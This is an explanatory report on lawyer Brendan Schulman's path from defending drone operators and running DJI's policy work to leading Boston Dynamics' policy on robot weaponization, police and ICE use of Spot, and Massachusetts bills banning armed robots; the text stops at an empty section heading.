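# Brendan Schulman and Boston Dynamics' policy work on robot regulation

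## Brendan Schulman's move from drone law to robot policy

Brendan Schulman is a lawyer who has led policy and government relations at the robot maker Boston Dynamics since September 2021. He previously defended drone operators against federal regulators and then ran policy for DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market in small drones. Since he joined Boston Dynamics, the company has limited what customers may do with its robots, backed state bills against armed robots and asked the federal government to support American robotics.

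Boston Dynamics, based in Waltham, Massachusetts, makes advanced mobile robots, which move through varied surroundings on legs or by other agile means, unlike a fixed factory arm. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded it with his students more than 30 years ago. One of those students, the former chief executive Robert Playter, told a US Senate forum that the company turned to commercial products only after decades of research. Its best-known product is Spot, a four-legged robot sold to industry, researchers, police and government agencies. It also makes Stretch, a warehouse robot, and Atlas, a humanoid that is due to start its first industrial work at a Hyundai car plant in Georgia, according to the company's *Media Coverage* page.

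Hyundai bought a majority stake in Boston Dynamics in 2021 and aims to build a factory that can make 30,000 robots a year by 2028, according to KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, cites a May report that the company was making only four Atlas robots a month. Prasad, previously Amazon's head scientist for Alexa and artificial general intelligence, became CEO on 7 October 2026. Playter had left in February, and Jones (2026), in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*, lists the chief operating, strategy and technology officers among the others who left.

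Schulman seems to have stayed. The latest dated report to call him vice president of policy and government relations is Bloomberg Government's *Boston Dynamics Calls for DC Support as Robot Rivalries Heat Up* (2026), published on 29 May. Prasad arrived after that, but no news of Schulman's departure has followed. He deals with lawmakers, regulators and the public on the company's behalf, with some outside help. A U.S. Senate lobbying record lists Boston Dynamics as the client of an outside lobbyist from November 2023, for work on federal policy that would support the robotics industry.

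### The Pirker case

Schulman built and flew model airplanes as a hobby long before he went to court over them. The case that made him well known began on 17 October 2011, when Raphael Pirker, a Swiss national, flew a Ritewing Zephyr, a five-pound styrofoam model carrying a camera, around the University of Virginia. A client was paying Pirker for pictures of the campus and its medical center.

On 27 June 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, ordered Pirker to pay $10,000 for operating an aircraft carelessly or recklessly. It had never before fined a drone operator for that. According to the NTSB's *Opinion and Order* (2014), the complaint alleged that he flew the drone as low as 10 feet and as high as 1,500 feet, through a tunnel with moving vehicles, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at a person on a sidewalk, who had to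 dodge it.

Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents and also hears challenges to FAA penalties. Schulman moved to dismiss the case, challenging the legal basis of the fine without addressing the quality of the flying. The rule against reckless operation applies to "aircraft", and the FAA had for decades handled model aircraft separately. In a 1981 circular, it asked hobbyists to follow voluntary safety guidelines, including a 400-foot ceiling. In 2007 it published a policy notice stating that people who flew for business could not rely on the circular. But the FAA had not first published a draft of the notice and taken public comment, the procedure that makes a federal rule binding.

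On 6 March 2014 Patrick Geraghty, an administrative law judge at the NTSB, accepted the argument and threw out the fine. GPS World's *FAA Enforcement Action Dimissed against Commercial Drone User* (2014) reproduces his findings that the legal definitions of "aircraft" did not include model aircraft, and that the 2007 notice was either a non-binding policy statement or an invalid attempt to make a rule. He reasoned that if the FAA were right, someone who threw a paper plane could fall under federal flight regulations.

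Press accounts overstated the ruling. One example is the headline of Lowy's (2014) Associated Press report, *FAA has no jurisdiction over small commercial drones, judge rules*. Geraghty had found that no enforceable rule on model aircraft existed when Pirker flew. He expressly declined to decide how far the agency's authority reached, which left open whether the FAA could write such a rule.

The FAA appealed to the full board the next day, and the appeal suspended the ruling. Schulman answered in May with the *Respondent's Reply Brief* (2014), which he signed for his New York law firm, Kramer Levin. He called the prosecution "an alleged policy violation in search of a regulation" and pointed out that the FAA's own investigative report left blank the space for listing the regulations Pirker had broken. He attached seventeen letters in which the agency had told other people to stop flying for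 business, citing the 2007 notice as its authority. He also argued that a penalty without fair notice of the rule is unlawful. Most ambitiously, he claimed that Congress had given the FAA power only over "navigable airspace", which generally starts 500 feet up, so most of Pirker's flight was outside its reach.

The board reversed Geraghty on 17 November 2014. It started from the statute, in which Congress had defined "aircraft" broadly enough to cover anything built or used to fly, with no exception for models or machines without a pilot aboard. Schulman had argued that the regulations for kites, unmanned balloons and unmanned rockets proved that the FAA names a device when it means to regulate it, and that it had never named model airplanes. The board noted that those regulations exempt the devices from the general flight rules as a kind of aircraft, which would make no sense if an unmanned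 device could not be an aircraft. It also found that the FAA's request for voluntary compliance in the 1981 circular was not a promise never to punish dangerous flying.

Schulman lost on the definition, and the board's reading of it is hard to fault. But the board did not rule on whether the 2007 ban on business flights was binding, or on the 500-foot argument. It sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had been reckless.

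That hearing never took place because Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting anything. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2015) dates the agreement to 16 January 2015. According to AIN's *Pirker, FAA Settle Penalty for Alleged Unsafe Drone Operation* (2015), he cited the time that further appeals would take and the FAA's new reliance on a statute passed after his flight, which made the case less useful to the commercial drone industry.

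While the Pirker appeal was pending, Schulman took on a more sympathetic client, Texas EquuSearch, a volunteer group that looks for missing people. An FAA employee had emailed the group, objecting to its use of model aircraft. Schulman (2014) petitioned a federal appeals court, arguing that the agency had no rational ground for allowing a hobbyist's flight and forbidding the same flight by an unpaid searcher. The court dismissed the suit because the email had no legal consequences and so there was nothing to review, but that reasoning helped the group. ABC13's *Texas EquuSearch says it will resume drone after federal court ruling* reported that EquuSearch had announced it would fly again.

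### Policy work at DJI

In January 2015 a DJI Phantom, a small consumer drone, came down on the White House lawn. In an interview DroneXL published in 2023, Schulman said this was probably the single event that persuaded DJI to look for a policy chief. The company announced his appointment as vice president of policy and legal affairs on 15 July 2015. In its press release, DJI (2015) credited him with proposing a "micro" category of drones to the FAA in 2014. Under the proposal, the lightest drones would face less strict rules on the ground that they can do less harm.

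Much of Schulman's work in the states was defensive. By his count, legislators were filing about 300 drone bills a year when he started, most of them restrictive. He and his allies fought many of these bills and offered a model law instead, which he said in 2023 was still in force in about 15 states with half the US population. His allies included DJI's competitors 3DR, Parrot and GoPro, with whom he started a trade association.

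Schulman helped write federal drone rules. In 2015, his first year at DJI, he worked on drone registration while a task force was advising the FAA on the subject. He was an original member of the Drone Advisory Committee, a panel of senior executives that the FAA set up in 2016, and Aviation Week's *Industry Pioneer Departs From DJI* reports that he served on three of the agency's rulemaking committees for unmanned aircraft. One of the main subjects was remote identification, in which a drone broadcasts its identity and position by radio in flight, much as a car shows a license plate. It addresses a common complaint from police, airports and neighbors that nobody can tell who is flying a drone overhead.

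DroneXL reported that Schulman pressed within the company for two safety features, geofencing and AirSense. Geofencing software compares a drone's satellite position with a map of sensitive sites, such as airports, and warns the pilot or stops the drone from entering. AirSense is a receiver that picks up position signals from nearby airplanes and helicopters and alerts the drone's pilot. Both features reduce risk during flight, whether or not the pilot has read the regulations.

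None of these devices could settle the dispute over DJI's nationality that dominated his last years there. US officials suspected that its drones sent data to China, and federal agencies began to restrict them. Schulman opposed bans by country of origin and asked for data-security standards that every maker would have to meet. DJI commissioned independent audits and worked with the Department of the Interior on a "Government Edition" that could not transmit data at all. In the 2023 interview, he said these efforts failed to persuade because nobody can prove a negative and any software update makes the last test out of date.

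He also came to think that the real issue had always been the military's reluctance to depend on Chinese suppliers for small drones, rather than data. He estimated that Chinese firms held about 90 percent of the market, and he called the military's concern understandable. He was more critical of the American drone companies that, in his view, had stoked fear of Chinese spying to compete with DJI. He argued that customers who believe drones are spying devices have reason to worry about American ones too.

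### The farewell letter and the new role

Schulman left DJI on 10 September 2021 with a letter to colleagues, published in full as *Brendan Schulman leaves DJI*. He wrote that the politicization of the industry had "played a significant role" in his decision and that others were treating the drone business as a pawn in a geopolitical game. He asked those who stayed to look for "fact-driven, risk-based policies and standards".

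Schulman's "main reason" for the move, ahead of politics, was a sense that the mission had ended. Rules on remote identification, flight over people, night flights and tests for recreational pilots had all been completed that year, and he expected the next round to take most of another decade. He said the shared effort's results included a growing list of more than 730 people rescued thanks to a drone. He did not explain how the rescues were counted, and some might have succeeded without a drone. The number is still effective advocacy, because a legislator who wants to ban drones has to answer it.

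The letter also contains his first description of the new job. He wrote that agile robots were starting to meet the public and were "prompting familiar misunderstandings, concerns, and fears". He meant to educate people and to argue for policies that promote innovation "while mitigating actual risks". His official biography is blander. *Brendan Schulman*, the version carried by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes him as working with policymakers and others on policy and ethics issues in "the integration of beneficial robots into society", and mentions his testimony in the US Congress and the British House of Commons. Another version, in Boston University's *Industry Panel Speakers*, includes his drone work but doesn't name DJI.

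### What carried over from drones to robots

Schulman himself linked the two jobs in his remark about familiar fears. The other continuities are inferences from what he and his employers did in each job.

Schulman tends to lead with benefits. His example for drones was a missing-persons charity in 2014 and the list of rescues in 2021. In a June 2024 interview, IoT World Today's *Boston Dynamics’ Brendan Schulman on AI-enabled Robot Ethics* (2024), he talked about a police Spot that had been shot. One robot that was shot is much weaker evidence than 730 rescues, but he was again arguing that a machine had made someone safer.

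He also still prefers rules that single out a harmful use and leave the technology alone. The micro-drone category and the data-security standards were both attempts to replace a broad restriction with one fitted to a particular risk. The same interview covered bills in three states on weaponizing robots, which broadly means mounting devices on them that are designed to threaten, injure or kill people. Such bills, of which the Responsible Robotics Act in Massachusetts is the main example, don't change the legal status of unarmed robots. But at DJI he spent much of his time on bills that other people had written against his product, while Boston Dynamics went to legislators with a prohibition of its own.

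Schulman has taken different positions on foreign competition in his two jobs. In 2021 he complained that geopolitics had made the drone industry a pawn. By May 2026 he was urging the U.S. government to support American robot makers as Chinese competition grew.

Safeguards carried over too, though in a weaker form. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale forbid customers to use its robots as weapons or to harm or intimidate any person or animal. In October 2022 it also led six companies in a public pledge not to weaponize their general-purpose robots, working with rivals much as drone makers do in their trade association. Unlike a geofence, which can stop a drone at the edge of an airport, a sales contract cannot physically prevent anyone from attaching a gun to a robot, and it gives the company a remedy only once it finds out.

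## Boston Dynamics' own limits on how its robots are used

### The 2022 pledge

In the months before October 2022, people posted videos of commercially available robots carrying weapons. Some had strapped high-powered guns to legged robots and explained how. According to Crowe's *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (2022), a few of the robots came from companies that later signed the letter. The signatories published it on 6 October, and Axios reported it as an exclusive in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

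The six companies that signed were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Open Robotics develops open-source robot software, and the others build robots. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells four-legged robots that compete with Spot at much lower prices.

The companies argued that arming these robots creates a new kind of danger, because anyone can buy one, control it remotely and send it into places where people live and work. They also said openly that they worried armed robots would damage public trust in the industry, which is a commercial concern as well as an ethical one.

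The firmest commitment in *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, as reproduced by ANYbotics, is that the signatories will not weaponize their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software behind them, or support anyone else who does. Because the pledge covers only "general-purpose" robots, a signatory could still design a military robot from scratch. The software promise is also hard to keep for a company like Open Robotics, which gives its code away and so can't refuse to sell it to someone who would weaponize it.

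The companies made weaker promises about how customers use their robots. They will review intended applications "when possible" and "explore" technical features that could reduce the risk of weaponization, but they named no feature and set no deadline. It is hard to see what a robot's equivalent of a drone's geofence would be, since no signal identifies the load on its back as a rifle.

They asked lawmakers to help promote safe use and to prohibit misuse, though the letter does not define weaponization or include a draft law. They also called on every other organization and researcher in robotics to make a similar pledge.

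The companies made an exception, writing that they were not objecting to "existing technologies that nations and their government agencies use" for defense and law enforcement. On a narrow reading, this only exempts equipment already in service, such as armed military drones, and the companies would still refuse to help a government put a gun on Spot. That reading fits the rest of the letter better, because the promise not to support weaponization has no exception for government customers. But the wording is loose, and robots that are new today will be existing technology in a few years.

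Gizmodo noted that the pledge does not rule out an unarmed Spot carrying ammunition to soldiers or helping police pick out people to stop and frisk. When the site asked whether Boston Dynamics' police work contradicted its promises, a spokesperson pointed to a company blog post on ethics. The pledge also has no enforcement mechanism, so no signatory can inspect, fine or expel another.

Schulman's part in the letter is not on record. Companies signed it, and Robert Playter, then chief executive, made the case to the press. Playter told Axios that "the public needs to know they can trust" the technology, and that this required a policy against bad actors. Schulman had run the company's policy work for a year by then, so he very likely contributed to the letter. He has since discussed the subject in public, including in a July 2023 conversation with the Institute for Accountability in the Digital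 Age about how to prevent weaponization and who should monitor accountability.

### How a police department buys Spot

Boston Dynamics backs the pledge with a company policy, its *Ethical Principles*, that covers more than weapons. The company refuses to work with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons or "autonomous targeting systems", and it says the use of robots must comply with privacy and civil rights laws. If someone is using a robot for harm, it promises "appropriate measures to mitigate that misuse", but doesn't name any.

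The Massachusetts State Police bought one Spot in 2020 and another in 2022. A trooper on the bomb squad told Kelly (2025), in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing*, that each cost about $250,000 with add-ons and that state grants paid for most of it. The force hopes to buy a third, and that purchase would start with a conversation about what the robot is for. Boston Dynamics says in a blog post that it uses this conversation to understand the customer's plans and explain its own rules. Before it ships a robot to a public-safety agency, the company also requires an outline of exactly how the agency will use it.

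A police force buying Spot would then accept Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, whose current version dates from 11 December 2025. One paragraph, which applies only to public-safety buyers, requires them to prepare a communications strategy about public use of the robot and review it with the company, though this is a weaker requirement than getting its approval. According to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass*, the terms also require American police to adopt and publish a policy on how they will use Spot before deploying it. The published policy is probably more useful to residents than the communications strategy, because they can hold the police to it.

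Police own a Spot robot once it is delivered, but they do not own its software. A trooper drives the robot with a tablet that looks like a video game controller, watching live video from the robot's camera. Spot handles much of its own navigation and can run some missions autonomously, but in police work a person makes the decisions.

### If a customer arms the robot

If the force later bolted a shotgun to its new Spot, the police would be in breach of the terms even if the gun never hurt anyone. The ban on weapons also covers using the robot "to enable any weapon".

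The penalty for breaking that clause is mild. The prohibited uses are listed in the warranty section, and the stated consequence is loss of the warranty. The warranty lasts twelve months unless the customer has bought a longer service plan, so it may already have expired on an older robot. Boston Dynamics can also refuse further shipments to a customer in default, and it keeps its other legal remedies, which would ordinarily include a lawsuit. Its best leverage is probably the software, which the customer never owns. The company did not answer when WBUR, the Boston station whose report NHPR carried, asked what happens after a breach.

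None of these remedies would stop the robot during a police operation, and the company would probably learn of the shotgun only from a news report or a repair request. The company has much more control before delivery, when it can refuse the sale.

Schulman argues that no manufacturer can police its customers in the long run. The terms of sale give his argument a little support, because they let universities that bought at a discount resell their robots after two years to non-academic institutions that have not been through the original review. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group wary of police robots, similarly told Kelly that "you can't really rely on the goodwill of a particular company" and that laws should set the rules, as they do for guns. The argument is also convenient for a manufacturer, because it moves the responsibility to legislators and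 a law would bind competitors that have made no such promises.

The Thermonator, a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back, is sold in the United States. Boston Dynamics identifies it as a rebranded robot from Unitree, a competitor that signed the same pledge. This does not establish that Unitree knew about the flamethrower. If Unitree knowingly supplied the robots for this use, it broke the pledge. If the seller bought them without explaining what they were for, the pledge's customer review did not catch it. In either case, a voluntary promise failed to keep a weapon off a signatory's robot, which is consistent with Schulman's argument.

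The example is less damaging to Boston Dynamics' own controls, because the company sells a $100,000 machine mostly to industrial firms and public agencies and can talk to each buyer, which a company selling cheap robots in volume can't do. His argument is strongest for cheap robots, which are also the ones a private person is most likely to arm.

### Police use

The police controversies over Spot have so far had little to do with guns. The New York Police Department cut short a $94,000 contract for the robot in 2021 after videos showed Spot entering a public housing project. Critics objected to the robot's role in surveillance and to the expense when city budgets were tight. The department later restarted the program and bought two robots, Boston Dynamics told Kelly. In Honolulu, police used a Spot to interact with homeless residents, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics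 robot dogs without running a competition* (2026).

By November 2025, more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams (police units for armed standoffs and similar emergencies) in the United States and Canada were using Spot, according to Boston Dynamics. Houston had three of the robots and Las Vegas had one. Police are still a minority of customers, and most of the roughly 2,000 Spots in operation worldwide are in industry, but Schulman told Kelly that law enforcement interest had surged over the previous two years.

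Much of the work is what the company advertises. In 2024, a Spot helped assess a chemical accident at a middle school in North Andover, Massachusetts. In 2022, in St. Petersburg, Florida, one approached a man who had crashed his car while trying to kidnap his son, so that officers could see whether the man was armed.

The best-known case is a 2024 standoff in Hyannis, on Cape Cod. A man had taken his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The State Police sent in Spot to corner him, and he shot the robot. Officers then used tear gas and arrested him. Schulman cited this shooting in his 2024 interview as a case of a robot protecting an officer. The State Police made a more careful claim in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), saying that the robot removed the need to send people in "at that stage of response" and "may have prevented" an exchange of gunfire with an officer. That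 is plausible, and a camera-equipped robot that can climb stairs and open doors is clearly useful when someone inside a house is shooting.

The same case shows that the company's rule on intimidation is hard to apply. John Ragosa, the trooper who operated the robot, told Kelly that it did its job and that the suspect was "stunned, thinking 'What is this dog?'" Few people would object to startling a hostage-taker, but the clause makes no exception for police and does not define intimidation. Schulman's praise suggests that the company accepts the Hyannis deployment. If so, it must draw a line between cornering an armed man and frightening a crowd that its terms do not specify.

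Ryan Calo, who teaches robotics law at the University of Washington, thinks police should draw that line themselves, in writing and in advance. He supports using robots in specified situations and warns that overuse would "further dehumanize police to the public". Bomb squads have used ground robots since the 1980s, and Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, questions whether legs add enough mobility to justify the cost and complexity.

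### The ICE purchase

On 27 August 2026 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, published a plan to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spot robots and accessories. The plan appeared in a public database of forthcoming purchases run by its parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). ICE did not plan to seek competing bids. It said the work would take place at Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, without explaining the choice, and expected the work to end in April 2027.

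A day later, the agency posted a second document requesting market information on four-legged robots in general. Caldwell (2026) reported in *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* that it included draft specifications and did not guarantee an order. Terpstra (2026) reported in *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* that by 29 September ICE had a contract to start using Spot.

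Terpstra describes the purpose as searching places that could be hazardous to people, such as tunnels at the southwestern border. The August plan was similar, listing inspection, "situational awareness" and hazard assessment. Berkemeyer relays a senior DHS official's statement to NBC News that the robots would not make arrests. They could still take part in raids. ICE spokespeople have been less restrictive. One told WBUR that the robot could help in "tactically uncertain environments" and let officers resolve some incidents without immediately going in. Another, quoted in FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, spoke of giving officers the tools they need to arrest and remove people.

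Boston Dynamics answered through an unnamed spokesperson, in a statement that WHDH (2026) published in full. The company said that it sells to many government agencies and that its robots keep people "out of harm's way". It listed typical uses, including gas detection, suspicious packages, search and rescue, and confined spaces. It also said that its terms, its ethical principles and the 2022 pledge all prohibit weaponization.

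The ban on weapons does not address most critics' objections to ICE's plan. The Next Web found nothing in the plan to suggest weapons. Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, objected to giving ICE "a camera-equipped canine that can open doors". Other privacy advocates asked how long ICE would keep the recordings and whether it would add facial recognition. Boston Dynamics had said that four robots guarding World Cup sites that summer had no facial recognition, but its statement on ICE does not mention facial recognition.

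Humphries (2026), who photographed a protest outside Boston's Museum of Science on 19 September, recorded similar fears among protesters about surveillance, loss of privacy and the intimidation of immigrant communities. In *Robodogs*, a notice for a further rally at the company's Waltham headquarters on 20 October, Anne Fabiny of the De-ICE Action Network promised to keep protesting until Boston Dynamics "terminates ICE's license to use robot dogs". It is unclear whether the company could do that, because buyers own their robots outright and the company owns only the software.

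Some of the campaign's factual claims need checking. The petition *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug* states that the company has sold ICE four robots, but later refers to a "planned sale". Four is possible, since ICE's budget would cover between four and eight at the $250,000 that the Massachusetts State Police paid for each equipped robot. The Next Web used a list price near $75,000 and estimated a number in the low tens. Neither estimate confirms the number in the contract.

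The petitioners also want Massachusetts to take back a $25 million tax credit that they say the state awarded the company, but they cite no record for the amount. Their claim that the robots can attack people with "toxic irritants" is the most doubtful of the three. Nothing in ICE's published plan or the company's list of uses supports it, and using Spot that way would breach the terms of sale. ICE paid the Canadian manufacturer Icor Technology about $78,000 for a robot that deploys smoke bombs, so the petitioners may have confused that robot with Spot.

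Boston Dynamics has rules relevant to the critics' real concerns, though it left them out of its statement. Its terms forbid intimidation, and its principles rule out customers who break privacy and civil rights laws. The privacy rule adds little to the law because it covers only illegal conduct, and much of what worries people about a robot carrying a camera into a building may be legal. The intimidation rule is broader, but the company has never defined intimidation, and to enforce the rule it would have to be willing to tell a federal agency that the agency had broken it.

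Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that any such rule would help when it mattered. He imagined ICE agents using the robots to corral migrants during a chase. He told FedScoop that the checks in that situation are the agent holding the controller, how the government has set up the network, and lawsuits or oversight afterwards, "not a vendor override". He is right about the moment of abuse, but he gives less weight to the period before it, when the company can turn down a buyer or insist on the public use policy that its terms require of American law enforcement. If ICE's policy stated where the robots may go, what they record and who sees the footage, it would answer more of the protesters' questions than the ban on weapons does.

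## Proposed laws against armed robots

Boston Dynamics has supported bills against armed robots in Massachusetts and New York. The Massachusetts bill, commonly called the Responsible Robotics Act, has advanced further. A state law could bind people who never signed a contract with the company, such as rival manufacturers, their customers and anyone who buys a robot second-hand.

### Origins of the Massachusetts bill

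State Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and State Senator Michael Moore filed the bill in September 2023, after working on it with Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts. In the ACLU's announcement, Schulman said that "makeshift efforts to weaponize general purpose robots" threatened public trust, and that Boston Dynamics was proud to have helped develop the legislation. MassRobotics, an innovation hub for robotics companies, called Boston Dynamics "the lead sponsor of the bill", although the two legislators were its formal sponsors.

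Boston Dynamics had little to lose from a ban, because it had already promised not to arm its robots and customers could still legally use an unarmed Spot. Schulman testified for the bill before the legislature's Judiciary Committee on 21 November 2023. Micaelah Morrill of MassRobotics, who appeared with him, told the committee that clear guidelines help startups.

The ACLU of Massachusetts was at least as worried about the police. Its written testimony for that hearing, *Support H.4103 & S.2483 The Responsible Robotics Act* (2023), began with Dallas, where officers killed a suspect in 2016 with a robot carrying explosives, the first known case of its kind in the United States. The testimony also cited a Connecticut teenager who had mounted a handgun on a drone, and a South African company that planned to sell pepper-spray drones for crowd control. The group welcomed the 2022 pledge but called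 voluntary statements insufficient, writing, "Laws, on the other hand, have teeth." It also wanted police to get a warrant before sending a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to go.

These aims were compatible because the police rules would apply to some of Boston Dynamics' customers but restrict them only lightly. Police could still buy Spot and use it unarmed.

At the next hearing, on 15 July 2025, Kelly Peterson, Boston Dynamics' assistant general counsel for compliance, testified for the company instead of Schulman (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*). Peterson said the last thing the industry needed was consumers arming robots, and described YouTube videos of people "mounting machine guns to robot dogs and selling flamethrower-equipped robots". Grant Baker of the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade group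 for drone and robot makers, spoke of public trust, much as Schulman had in 2023.

### What H.5444 prohibits

The current text is H.5444, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). The House Ways and Means Committee substituted it for an earlier draft on 19 May 2026, the day before the House voted.

The bill defines a "robotic device" as anything that can move or fly and that operates at a distance from the person controlling or supervising it, by following commands or responding to sensors. That covers Spot and police drones, but also radio-controlled toy cars. This broad definition causes little trouble for the main offense, which also requires a weapon.

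The proposed Massachusetts ban defines a "weapon" as any device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or physically injure someone. Its examples include firearms, explosives, chemical irritants, weaponized lasers and projectiles such as rubber bullets, so it covers less-lethal force as well as guns. It would not obviously cover a drone that rams someone, because such a drone carries no weapon. This gap could matter in practice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) reported in June 2026 that Campus Guardian Angel planned pilot programs in Georgia and Florida schools with drones that crash into an attacker or shoot irritants. In Massachusetts, the ban would make the irritants illegal, while the crashing would probably fall under ordinary assault law.

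The main prohibition of the three in H.5444 would make it a crime to knowingly manufacture, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate an armed robot. A first offender would face two and a half to five years in state prison, or 18 months to two and a half years in a county jail. Judges could not suspend the sentence or reduce it below 18 months, and a fourth conviction would carry 10 to 15 years. Massachusetts imposes much the same terms for carrying a gun without a license.

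The other two prohibitions also apply to unarmed robots. One bans using a robot to threaten a crime or criminally harass someone, and the other bans using one to physically restrain a person or try to. The maximum penalty for a first offense is two and a half years in jail and a $1,000 fine.

The bill would fully exempt the US Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard, as well as defense companies for robots covered by a Defense Department contract. The state attorney general could also grant waivers to defense companies, to developers of technology that detects or prevents weaponization, and for education or entertainment.

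Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages or a court order, and a winning plaintiff would also recover legal fees. The 2023 version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill S.2483*, would have given plaintiffs more, with fixed damages of $500 to $2,000 and possible punitive damages. Fixed damages would have helped someone who was frightened by a robot but could not prove a financial loss.

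### From fines to prison

In 2023 the proposed penalty for arming a robot was a fine of $5,000 to $25,000. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2024) first added prison terms in July 2024. The Judiciary Committee had merged the Sabadosa and Moore bills with another legislator's bill on penalties for misusing drones, which may explain the change. Sabadosa kept the prison terms when she refiled her bill in January 2025 as H.1978, *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025). The committee added the 18-month minimum that October in H.4637, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2025).

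The minimum is hard to defend for the least serious cases. Someone who mounts pepper spray on a toy car as a prank would face the same 18-month minimum as someone who mounts a machine gun on a robot dog. Michael Day, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, argued for acting before a tragedy. According to the Athol Daily News, he cited a Tennessee man arrested while preparing to bomb an energy substation by drone and an Arizona teenager sentenced for planning a drone bombing of a Phoenix pride parade. Both cases show the danger is real, but the authorities caught both men under existing law. H.5444 would add most to existing law when someone arms a robot but prosecutors cannot prove a plan to hurt anybody.

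### Warrants and reports

H.5444 has separate exceptions for police. They may possess or operate a robot carrying a weapon or a disrupter (a device that bomb squads use to disable a suspected explosive) to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to conduct related testing or training. In its 2023 testimony, the ACLU gave the example of blowing open a door in an emergency.

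The rules on warrants and reporting changed more than the public discussion suggests.

| Version | First-offense penalty for arming a robot | Police robots under the warrant rule | Police records |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.2483, 2023 | Fine of $5,000 to $25,000 | Ground robots, armed or unarmed | Available on request |
| H.1978, January 2025 | 18 months to 5 years in jail or prison | All robots and drones | Quarterly report on every use |
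| H.4637, October 2025 | Same range, with 18 months as a firm minimum | All robots and drones | Quarterly report on every use |
| H.5444, May 2026 | Same as October 2025 | Only those with a weapon or disrupter | Quarterly report on those only |

Both 2025 texts would require police to get a warrant before sending any robot onto private property, or using one for surveillance or tracking, if an officer would need a warrant to do the same. H.5444 limits that rule to robots carrying a weapon or disrupter. The surveillance part would then have little effect, because the bill already forbids police to operate an armed robot for anything except explosives, emergency property destruction and training. The rule does not cover unarmed drones and Spots, which are far more useful for watching people.

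Day nevertheless told the House that police would need a warrant to send a drone or robot into any situation where physical entry required one. That was true of the October draft. Boston Dynamics and several startups showed legislators their robots at an event on 22 July 2026. MassRobotics' account of the event, *Robotics Companies Showcase Innovation at the Massachusetts Statehouse*, also describes the warrant rule as covering robots and drones in general, and says the ACLU had endorsed the bill.

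The change would have a limited effect on searches by unarmed robots because the federal and state constitutions still restrict them, and the ACLU had described the original rule as an application of existing law. But residents would lose the right to sue under this law over an unarmed robot's search. They would also lose the reports on most police robots, including any on a deployment like the one at Hyannis. The narrower text would reduce paperwork for Boston Dynamics' police customers, though nothing on the public record shows that the company asked for it.

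### Four cases

It is unclear whether the Massachusetts bill would cover a hobbyist who mounts a flamethrower on a robot dog. The January 2025 text listed flamethrowers as weapons, and Peterson told legislators that July that the act addressed such robots. The October redraft dropped the word, and H.5444 does not restore it. A prosecutor could still argue that the list is only a set of examples, but the hobbyist could answer that this flamethrower was designed to clear brush. Throwflame, which sells the Thermonator, has made that defense harder for its own customers. When the Massachusetts bill appeared in 2023, the company told Gizmodo for *Massachusetts Wants to Ban Gun-Wielding Robots* that the answer to a bad armed robot was "a good robot with a weapon". The hobbyist's safest course would be to get an entertainment waiver, though restoring flamethrowers to the list would remove the doubt.

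H.5444 would let a bomb squad send Spot toward a suspicious package with a disrupter on its back. The robot would need a warrant to enter a home only if officers would need one, so it could also enter in an emergency that allows officers in without a warrant. The bill is less well drafted on training. It permits training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but clause (iii) is the training clause itself, and bomb disposal is in clause (i). The Judiciary Committee made this apparent mistake in July 2024, and nobody has corrected it since. A court would probably work out what the legislature meant, but bomb technicians who could face prison should not have to rely on that.

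H.5444 would forbid police from repeating what Dallas officers did in 2016. Its emergency exception covers only the destruction of property, not force against a person, even when the danger to life is immediate. The Athol Daily News therefore described the exception too broadly when it reported that police could use armed robots for "imminent threats". Police also could not use a robot to deliver tear gas to a barricaded gunman, because the bill counts irritants as weapons.

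The restraint clause could make it a crime for police to use even an unarmed robot. It applies to people acting with official authority, and the police exceptions cover only robots with a weapon or disrupter. If cornering the Hyannis gunman counted as trying to restrain him physically, the trooper operating the robot would have committed a crime under H.5444. Supporters presumably do not intend that, but the bill does not define restraint.

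The ban on weapons would not affect ICE's purchase of unarmed Spots. If ICE armed one in Massachusetts, the Defense Department exemption would not apply, because ICE belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. The police exception probably would not apply either. H.5444 takes its definition of "law enforcement agency" from chapter 6E of the state's laws, which covers the training and certification of Massachusetts police, so the term very likely excludes federal agencies.

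ICE would then face a stricter ban than the State Police, but the warrant and reporting rules would not apply to it. The prohibitions on threats, harassment and restraint would nominally cover its agents, but federal officers are generally immune from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorizes and their duties reasonably require. The law also could not apply to a robot at Fort Benning in Georgia, where ICE planned to do its work.

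### Progress in Massachusetts

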